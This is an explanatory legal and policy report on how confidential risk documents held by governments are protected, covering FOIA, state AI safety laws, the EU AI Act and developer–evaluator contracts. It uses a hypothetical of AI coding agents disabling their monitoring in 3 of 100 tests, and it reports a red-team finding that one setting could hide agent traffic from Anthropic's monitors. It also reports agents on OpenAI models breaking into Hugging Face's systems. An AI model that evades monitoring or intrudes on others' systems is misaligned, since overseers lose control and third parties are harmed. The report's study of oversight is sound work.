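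The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required. The Justice Department advises agencies to consider both conditions, and accepts that an agency's long history of protecting similar records can imply an assurance.

The new test makes Gulfside's $200 million forecast much easier to protect. Under the old test, Gulfside would have had to explain how competitors could exploit a figure that is mainly embarrassing. Now it has to show that it keeps the figure private and, to be safe, that the government promised to keep it private too. Exemption 4 still would not cover an agency's own opinion of Gulfside, except where that opinion repeats the company's information.

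Exemption 8 fills this gap for financial regulators by covering material in or related to examination, operating or condition reports prepared by them or for their use. ACUS's *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995), a recommendation from a federal body that advises on agency procedure, describes the protection as unusual. A federal AI regulator could not rely on Exemption 8 and would need Exemption 4 or a special statute like California's exemption for AI reports.

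Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record under an exemption has also had to show either that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects or that another law prohibits disclosure. It must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

The HSBC report became a test of this rule. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed requested it in July 2019, and the Justice Department withheld all of it. In 2024 an appeals court sent the case back because nobody had adequately considered whether parts of it could be released without harm. The trial judge, Rudolph Contreras, then read the redacted report and ruled in January 2026 that the department could withhold every page.

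He didn't accept all of the department's arguments. He thought further redactions would stop criminals from exploiting the weaknesses described in the report. He doubted that a bank facing prosecution would cooperate much less if part of a report might become public, but he accepted that its employees would answer more guardedly. That justified withholding many of the monitor's findings, but not routine passages about how the monitor had worked.

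The court allowed the whole report to be withheld because of the likely reaction of foreign regulators, who might stop sharing information if the United States released any of it. This is the least convincing part of the ruling because the reasoning has no obvious limit. It depends on how an outsider might react to a release, not on what the released pages contain, so it would cover even a table of contents. It could not be used to withhold an ORSA report on a purely domestic insurer. Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed. *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit*, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed with two banking associations, supports the government.

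### Suing to stop a release

A FOIA exemption allows an agency to withhold a document but does not require it to. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court concluded that a firm cannot use FOIA to block a release but can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency decisions. The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA* explains that firms usually argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids federal employees to disclose business data without authority. Firms cannot sue directly under that statute.

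These suits are hard to win. The firm has to justify secrecy, and the judge normally considers only the record that the agency compiled before the lawsuit. If the agency and the firm make equally plausible predictions about the effects of release, the agency wins. Courts have refused to read sworn statements that a firm had not given the agency earlier, so Gulfside should put its best evidence in its letter of objection. This can work, as it did when a court permanently barred NASA from releasing information because the agency had dismissed McDonnell Douglas's evidence without offering any of its own.

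A 1987 executive order requires federal agencies to notify a firm before they release information that the firm has properly marked as commercially sensitive, to consider the firm's objections, and to explain in writing why they reject any of them (Reagan Library, 1987). The order creates no right that a firm can enforce in court.

The time a firm has to object to disclosure varies widely. The Commerce Department allows seven working days, or ten if the firm asks for an extension, and treats silence as no objection, according to eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally allows 30 calendar days, according to FindLaw. Under the Commerce rule, the objection may itself be open to a FOIA request, so a firm shouldn't quote in it the secrets it is trying to protect.

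An insurer may never receive the notice if its report came to the agency through a state commissioner. The executive order defines the submitter as whoever provides the records, which can be a state government. Commerce's rule is better because it includes anyone who supplied the information "directly or indirectly". A commissioner who sends a report to a federal agency should ask the agency to notify the insurer as well.

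### Legislatures, prosecutors, foreign courts and whistleblowers

On its face, Vermont's bar on subpoenas covers those from state legislative committees. The full legislature could repeal the bar, but a committee acting alone could not. Neither a state statute nor a private contract can override Congress's subpoena power, and FOIA gives federal agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. A report's holder can ask a congressional committee to read it in closed session or without taking copies, but the committee can refuse. A letter from a single member of Congress is usually only a request.

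A state prosecutor who cannot subpoena the department can still subpoena Gulfside for its own copy. A federal grand jury, which investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges, can demand either copy, because state privileges do not bind it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a protective order from a civil lawsuit can block a grand jury's subpoena, and several have held that the subpoena always prevails. A court may also forbid a copy's holder from telling Gulfside about a criminal investigation, so the notice clause in a consultant's agreement needs an exception for such orders.

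A foreign court applies its own law to a copy held in its country, whatever the recipient promised the commissioner. In the HSBC case, Britain's FCA believed that publishing the monitor's report would be a crime under British law, but an American judge decided the matter under FOIA. The FCA could protect only its future documents, and it testified that it might refuse to share them if outsiders could obtain them through foreign courts. A commissioner can likewise decline to send a report abroad, but once it is sent, the commissioner cannot control what a foreign judge does with it.

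Whistleblowers already have the report, so they do not need to demand it. Suppose Breakwater's modeller concludes that Gulfside has lied to investors. An SEC rule bars anyone from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop the modeller from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither provision generally protects someone who gives the report to a newspaper. Breakwater's contracts with its staff should mention the 2016 Act's protection, because an employer that omits it loses some of the remedies it could seek from an employee who takes trade secrets.

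### Two demands in one week

Suppose a federal agency that follows the Commerce Department's notice periods has a copy of Gulfside's 2027 report. A journalist requests it on Monday 13 September 2027. Two days later, an investor who is suing Gulfside's auditor under federal securities law subpoenas Breakwater for the same report. The rules set the two objection deadlines, the answer date and the release date. The other dates are plausible guesses.

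| Day | Journalist's request | Investor's subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (13 September) | The agency receives the request | |
| 2 (15 September) | | The investor serves Breakwater and asks for the report by 15 October |
| 3 (16 September) | | Breakwater tells Gulfside and the commissioner, and suspends deletion |
| 7 (20 September) | Gulfside receives the agency's notice | |
| 16 (29 September) | Gulfside's objection is due | Breakwater's objection is due |
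| 22 (5 October) | Gulfside learns that the agency will release the pages on who manages which risks and withhold the rest | |
| 23 (6 October) | | The investor asks the court to order production |
| 25 (8 October) | | Gulfside asks to intervene, and Breakwater consents |
| 29 (12 October) | FOIA's normal 20 working days for answering the journalist end | |
| 32 (15 October) | The agency releases those pages unless a court stops it | Breakwater produces nothing, because no court has ordered it to |
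| 47 (30 October) | | Breakwater keeps the report past its agreed deletion date |
| 65 (17 November) | | The judge, after reading the report privately, orders Breakwater to give the forecast to the investor's lawyers and experts only |

Both objections are due on the same day, so Gulfside's lawyers should prepare them together. If Gulfside calls a page secret in one objection and ordinary in the other, it will have trouble defending that page in either. If Breakwater had waited until 24 September to pass on the subpoena, Gulfside would have had five days to respond, including a weekend.

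Gulfside doesn't sue over the pages about risk management because they mostly repeat what is already on its website. The investor gets the forecast because the claim arises under federal law. Gulfside could have argued that the investor should have asked it for the pages first, but it would then have faced a subpoena for its own copy.

The journalist can still sue the agency for the rest of the report. Leopold and BuzzFeed waited six and a half years for the January 2026 ruling, and by then the HSBC report was eleven years old.

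## What AI safety laws provide for confidential assessments

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest AI developers to send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments, which cover catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company. The three laws, which share much of their wording, exempt the summaries from public-records requests but lack most of the ORSA laws' provisions on consultants, subpoenas and privilege.

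All three laws apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

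### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, and does not need the office's approval.

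Suppose a developer assesses whether the AI agents that write its code could switch off the software monitoring them, and the agents succeed in 3 of 100 attempts. SB 53 requires the developer to summarise the assessment but does not specify what the summary must contain. The developer could report the figure or write that monitoring worked in most tests. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers.

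The word "any" also allows a developer to assess less. An insurer must conduct an ORSA every year, whereas SB 53 requires assessments only indirectly. Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, and then comply with it. If a developer's framework requires an assessment only before major changes, the developer may have nothing to summarise in a quarter with no such changes.

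The state receives only the summary. Unlike an insurance commissioner, the office has no power under SB 53 to demand the full assessment or its supporting papers. The law requires the office to review reports of safety incidents but does not require anyone to review the summaries.

The office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. The law does not define "personnel", so it is unclear whether contractors or officials from other agencies qualify. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. Legislators justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, whereas the ORSA laws justify confidentiality by the need to protect trade secrets. The safety argument fits the monitoring example well, because an attacker could exploit the weakness even if no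 competitor could. The argument is less convincing once the developer has fixed the weakness.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists confidentiality among the changes made to address the concerns of the bill's opponents. Legislators replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. These changes do not show whether developers will write more frankly for the office than they would have for the public.

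When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

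### Who else in government may see California's summaries

SB 53 lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. When sending them, the attorney general or the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause does not mention the summaries of developers' assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

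A judge could infer from the omission that the office may not share the summaries. An official worried about a summary could argue that the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing it with someone who needs to know. The first reading fits the text better, but it would prevent the office from warning a federal agency about a danger that had not yet caused harm.

The office could not solve this by treating the monitoring result as an incident. Most incidents the law covers involve actual injury or other harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and the 3 successes in 100 attempts happened in such a test.

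From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report about whistleblowers. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, so legislators might not learn from them how many summaries were submitted. With so few developers, incidents will also be hard to anonymise, particularly those the press has already covered.

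The office has opened a secure online portal for the summaries and incident reports. The public instructions in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* repeat the statutory schedule but don't include a template for the summaries, a retention period or rules on who may read them. The office could publish all three without new legislation.

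### New York's wider power to share

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office reports to the superintendent who also supervises New York's insurers, so its staff can ask colleagues how they handle ORSA reports.

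A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule. The office can also make rules to implement the Act, and could use them to set standard contents and a retention period. Its duty to guard the summaries is slightly weaker than California's, because it must take "reasonable" precautions and staff must be "authorized" to know the information rather than have a specific need for it.

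The larger difference is that New York's office can send the summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The office may weigh the risk to trade secrets or security, but doesn't have to. Recipients don't have to promise confidentiality or show that their own law would protect the summaries, whereas an insurance regulator must do both before receiving an ORSA report.

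Under the Act, New York's freedom-of-information law does not apply to "any report" that the office sends to another government body. This exemption protects a copy held by another New York agency, but not one sent to a federal agency or another state.

The exemption for the office's own copies also has a drafting problem. It covers a report of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A newspaper could argue that the exemption therefore does not apply. The office could reasonably answer that section 1421 requires the framework under which developers assess internal use, so the assessments arguably happen under that section even if the filing does not. A judge would probably accept this, since the newspaper's reading would leave the exemption with almost nothing to cover. The Legislature could remove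 the doubt by correcting the section number.

New York's annual report, due from 2028, may be more informative than California's. It must include aggregated information about incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore describe a weakness shared by several summaries, if doing so did not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

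New York does not require an independent audit, so the Act leaves auditors' duties and reports to contracts.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

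The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the Act that covers its framework, published reports, quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments and duty not to mislead. This gives the auditor a reason to compare a summary with the assessment behind it. In the monitoring example, an auditor could find the 3 successes and ask whether "worked in most tests" was a fair description. The California and New York laws do not assign this check to anyone.

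The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can impose security protocols, such as confidentiality terms, review on its premises, and limits on taking notes or on copying, keeping or removing documents. The Act does not impose a duty of confidentiality on the auditor, so the developer's terms determine what the auditor must keep secret. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act prohibits either company from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the results.

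A ban on taking notes would keep secrets out of the auditor's files, but it might also leave the auditor with no record of the evidence needed to defend a finding if the developer later disputed it. The auditor can disclose the restriction in the audit report, which must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed.

The report must also describe any material departures from the Act, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see. The developer must keep the full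 report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The state may therefore never see the full report. Redacting a security weakness makes sense before publication, because an attacker might read the report, but much less sense when the reader is the state's homeland security office, whose job includes preparing for such an attack. Keeping the full report out of state files reduces the damage from a breach, but Illinois could get the same benefit by letting officials read it at the developer's offices.

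The Act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state acquires them. Legislators evidently expected that it might, for instance if a developer volunteered a report or the attorney general obtained one in a lawsuit. The quarterly summaries are also exempt, and only staff with a specific need to know may access them. As in California, the clause on sharing with other officials covers incident reports but does not mention summaries.

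### California's laws on AI auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to be audited, but both affect what happens to audit results.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", outside evaluators that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider how an organisation manages conflicts of interest, and must account for cybersecurity lapses in its procedures for suspending one. Each designated organisation sends the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding. It may redact secrets but must keep the redacted text for five years.

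The annual report doesn't have to include findings about any developer. SB 813 contains no rule on who receives an audit report, what the developer must publish, or whether the auditor must keep the developer's information confidential. It leaves those questions to the contract between the developer and the auditor.

SB 813, however, makes audits more important in court. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer will want to tell the jury about its audit, but a judge is unlikely to let it do so while withholding the report from the plaintiff. SB 813 therefore gives plaintiffs another reason to seek audit reports and gives developers no new protection for them. This raises the chance that a damaging record will reach a plaintiff, which is a reason for developers to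 be less candid, although a favourable audit would also help their defence.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers, and the public can report them for misconduct, according to CalMatters.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to get a client's written permission before disclosing confidential information, unless an exception applied, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The exceptions included enforceable subpoenas, official inquiries by a state or federal regulator, the auditor's defence against a lawsuit by the client, and the proposed sale or merger of the auditor's practice. The exception for regulators covered answers to an inquiry, so it would not by itself have let an auditor warn a regulator unprompted.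 The exception for sales and mergers could have let a rival auditor see a developer's secrets while considering whether to buy the practice.

### The European Union's power to see the full assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators much more access than the American laws do. Article 91 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act requires it to keep and any further information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

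Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. In the monitoring example, an expert could rerun the 100 attempts instead of relying on the developer's description of them. The Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

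Article 78 protects the information that authorities collect. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. The duty of confidentiality also binds anyone else involved in applying the Act, including the independent experts. The Commission and national governments may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

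The deletion rule goes further than anything in the three state laws, but it sets no deadline. An authority that expects to compare this year's assessment with next year's can therefore argue that it still needs both.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, adds regular reporting. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks and to a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. In Illinois, by contrast, the regulator and the public both receive a redacted copy. The Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to conduct model evaluations, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

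None of these articles makes a document privileged in an American court, so a plaintiff in California could ask a developer for its copies of everything it sent to EU regulators.

### Testing agreements with governments

Developers also voluntarily let government institutes test their models. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under the agreements, the institute would have access to major new models before and after their release and would work with the companies on research. The announcement did not specify how long the institute may keep test results or who else in government may see them.

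Those unpublished terms could affect a public-records request. The institute is part of a federal agency, so FOIA applies to its copies. A developer would benefit from a written promise of confidentiality, which would make FOIA's exemption for business information easier to invoke.

A federal agreement could also affect what California receives. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a testing agreement barred a developer from sharing the results with anyone else, the developer could argue that it need not summarise them for California. The argument would be stronger for tests the institute ran than for the developer's own assessment of the same model, which the contract would be less likely to cover.

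In Britain, the AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to its records. The Act exempts information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence. It also exempts information whose release would harm commercial interests, unless the public interest favours disclosure.

### The laws compared

The table compares how each law treats documents that reach a government. "No rule" means the AI law contains no provision on the point, although a general law on public records or evidence may still apply. The table omits AB 1405 because that bill mainly regulates who may carry out audits.

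| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the government's copy | No rule on ownership | No rule on ownership | No rule on ownership | No rule | No rule on ownership, but authorities must protect trade secrets |
| Retention by the government | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Delete when no longer needed |
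| Consultants hired by the government | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Commission may appoint experts, who must keep confidentiality |
| Onward sharing | No rule for summaries | Allowed at the office's discretion | No rule for summaries or audit reports | No rule after reports reach the agency and Legislature | Allowed, with conditions for regulators outside the EU |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes, but it cites a doubtful section | Yes, including full audit reports and working papers | No rule | Duty of confidentiality, but no separate exemption |
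| Privilege in lawsuits | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Non-waiver | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Notice to the developer of a demand for its documents | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The lack of a non-waiver clause matters little because none of the state laws requires a developer to file legal advice. The gap on ownership also matters little while a document stays inside one office, but it would matter a great deal if the office hired a consultant. Three other gaps are harder to work around.

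### Lawsuits

A public-records exemption does not protect a document from a subpoena. If someone injured in a cyberattack sued the developer whose agents could switch off their monitors, they could subpoena California's office for the summary. California's general evidence law lets a public body refuse to disclose information it acquired in confidence if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. But the office would have to claim that privilege, a judge would have to weigh the two needs, and SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the developer about the subpoena.

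The plaintiff would probably ask the developer for the assessment first, because the developer has the full version, including the 3 successes. None of the three state laws protects that version. An ORSA-style privilege for the state's copy would therefore protect only the less revealing document.

A privilege for the developer's copy would keep evidence from injured people, and the environmental studies give only mixed support for the idea that it would improve compliance. The case for notice is much stronger, because notice would cost the state almost nothing and would let the developer ask for a protective order before its summary reached the other side.

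### Access to the full assessment

The American states have promised confidentiality but do not receive developers' full assessments. In California, an official who doubts a developer's summary can ask about it, but SB 53 does not require the developer to answer.

States could let officials read the full assessment at the developer's offices, much as US bank regulators now do with some highly sensitive material. The states would need staff who could judge whether a test result such as 3 successes in 100 attempts was alarming, and an emergency-management agency may not have any.

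The office could hire a consultant, but SB 53 does not make clear whether "personnel" includes contractors. If it excludes them, the law would bar the consultant from seeing anything. If it includes them, the law sets no rules on conflicts of interest or on how consultants reuse or delete the information they receive. Conflicts would be common because many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them. A state that demands full assessments should therefore set rules for consultants in the same law.

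### Copies that arrive by another route

A developer covered by all three state laws will normally file 12 summaries a year, four in each state. The exemptions protect each summary in the state where the developer filed it, but it is unclear whether they protect it elsewhere.

Suppose New York's office finds the monitoring result alarming and sends its copy to California's. California's exemption covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to Section 22757.12", the section that tells developers to file in California. Because New York's copy was filed under a New York law, a newspaper could argue that California must release it, even though an identical summary that the developer filed in California is exempt. Illinois's exemption is tied to its own filing duty in the same way. Legislators could fix this by borrowing the ORSA clause that protects material received from other regulators,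 and by requiring a written promise of confidentiality before each transfer.

Outside evaluators face a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body if other safeguards have failed. Suppose such an evaluator sees the 3 successes and believes that the developer's summary hides them. Members of the public can report safety incidents to California's office, but a result from a test designed to elicit the behaviour does not count as one. If the evaluator wrote to the office anyway, the exemption might not cover the letter, because it would not be a report filed by the developer under SB 53.

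The evaluator might not be protected either. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators removed contractors from it. An evaluator who wants to be able to warn the state has to get the developer's permission in advance, in the evaluation contract.

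## Agreements between AI developers and outside evaluators

Unlike an insurance consultant, who works for the regulator, an outside evaluator such as METR enters an AI company by invitation. None of the three state laws requires developers to admit outside evaluators until Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, so the two sides agree by contract on who comes in, what they may see and what they may publish. The developer has the stronger bargaining position because it can decline to sign. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public rarely sees these contracts and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

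Developers agree to this partly because evaluators find faults that their own staff have missed. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting mislabelled the agents' traffic, so the monitors would probably have missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed a different bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. An attacker would value the same knowledge, which explains why developers want a contract before they give evaluators access.

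### What a contract can and cannot do

In the earlier example, a developer's AI agents switched off their monitoring in 3 of 100 attempts. The developer's contract with an evaluator can require the evaluator to read that result on a company laptop, delete any notes within 30 days, and leave the figure out of a public report. If the evaluator breaks these terms, the developer can sue or end the evaluator's access.

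The contract binds only the parties who sign it. If a plaintiff injured in a cyberattack subpoenas the evaluator's notes, a judge can order the evaluator to produce them, even if it promised to keep them confidential. Evaluators have no equivalent of the ORSA clause that protects a consultant's copy. Keeping the notes on the developer's computers leaves the evaluator with less to hand over, but the plaintiff can then request them from the developer.

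A contract between a developer and an evaluator can set out how the evaluator must respond to a demand for information from a grand jury, a congressional committee or the European Commission, but it cannot stop them from making one.

### The negotiations over publication

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Late that month, leading AI executives signed a White House accord that called for independent evaluation but contained no details of how it should work.

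In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator's staff would take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having the company's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Reuters also saw an existing contract whose wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

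Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

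These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports. OpenAI said it did not claim a veto, but it kept the power to redact confidential information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company.

### What Anthropic and METR agreed

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

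The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Withholding privileged information avoids the risk of waiving privilege. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what they are doing.

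Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

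Anthropic has three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and METR's are the most generous. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR was its only member in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

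A favourable report from the first tier is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Unless the evaluator is allowed to announce that it did a review, outsiders would not know that a report was missing.

METR's own rights have changed a good deal during 2026, and not in a straight line:

| METR's work in 2026 | The developer's power over publication | What METR could say about redactions |
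|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March | Redact sensitive information, or veto the whole review | Whether there were any |
| Frontier Risk Report on four developers, May | Have confidential context removed, but not block the report | Whether they mattered to its conclusions |
| Report on an OpenAI security incident, August | Redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | How significant they were |
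| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Require redactions in narrow categories | Whether they were justified |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |

The November assessment came out after the October announcement but gave Anthropic broader redaction rights. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the assessment began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. The October terms therefore have not yet been seriously tested.

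OpenAI has continued to give outside evaluators access. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, that tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out the tests and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI does not appear to have published terms comparable to Anthropic's. The best guide to its position is still its reply to Reuters, which does not limit redactions to categories fixed in advance.

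### The developers' case

An evaluator who works in a developer's offices learns more than they could by requesting documents. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may overhear conversations outside the scope of their review and pick up unwritten knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent's performance. This information could help a rival catch up or an attacker break in. METR's two security incidents earlier in the year give developers some reason to worry even about a careful evaluator.

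Having evaluators work on site addresses much of the security concern because the data stay on the developer's machines, but it does less to protect information that evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor, similar to the one-year limit on certain senior US bank examiners who want to work for a bank they have supervised. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

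The measures that Reuters described would hinder evaluators more. An employee who doubts the company's safety claims will probably not say so in front of a company observer. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A ban on working at two developers at once, if it applied to whole organisations and not just to individuals, would also seriously limit evaluations while so few organisations can do this work. The separate METR team for Anthropic is a better arrangement, since METR can still assign other people to other companies.

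McCandlish also wrote, in defense of the November redactions, that publishing what is speeding up Anthropic's research would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. This is both a safety argument and a commercial one, and it deserves weight, but Anthropic also had a financial stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

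### The evaluators' case

Evaluators ask for editorial control because they depend on the developer for access. For METR, access is a greater difficulty than money. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, but donors cannot give it access inside OpenAI. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

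In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

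A ban on developer vetoes does not stop evaluators who want to keep their access from softening a report before the developer asks. A longer commitment might help, because an evaluator whose access is guaranteed for two years has less to lose from one harsh report than one who needs a new invitation each time.

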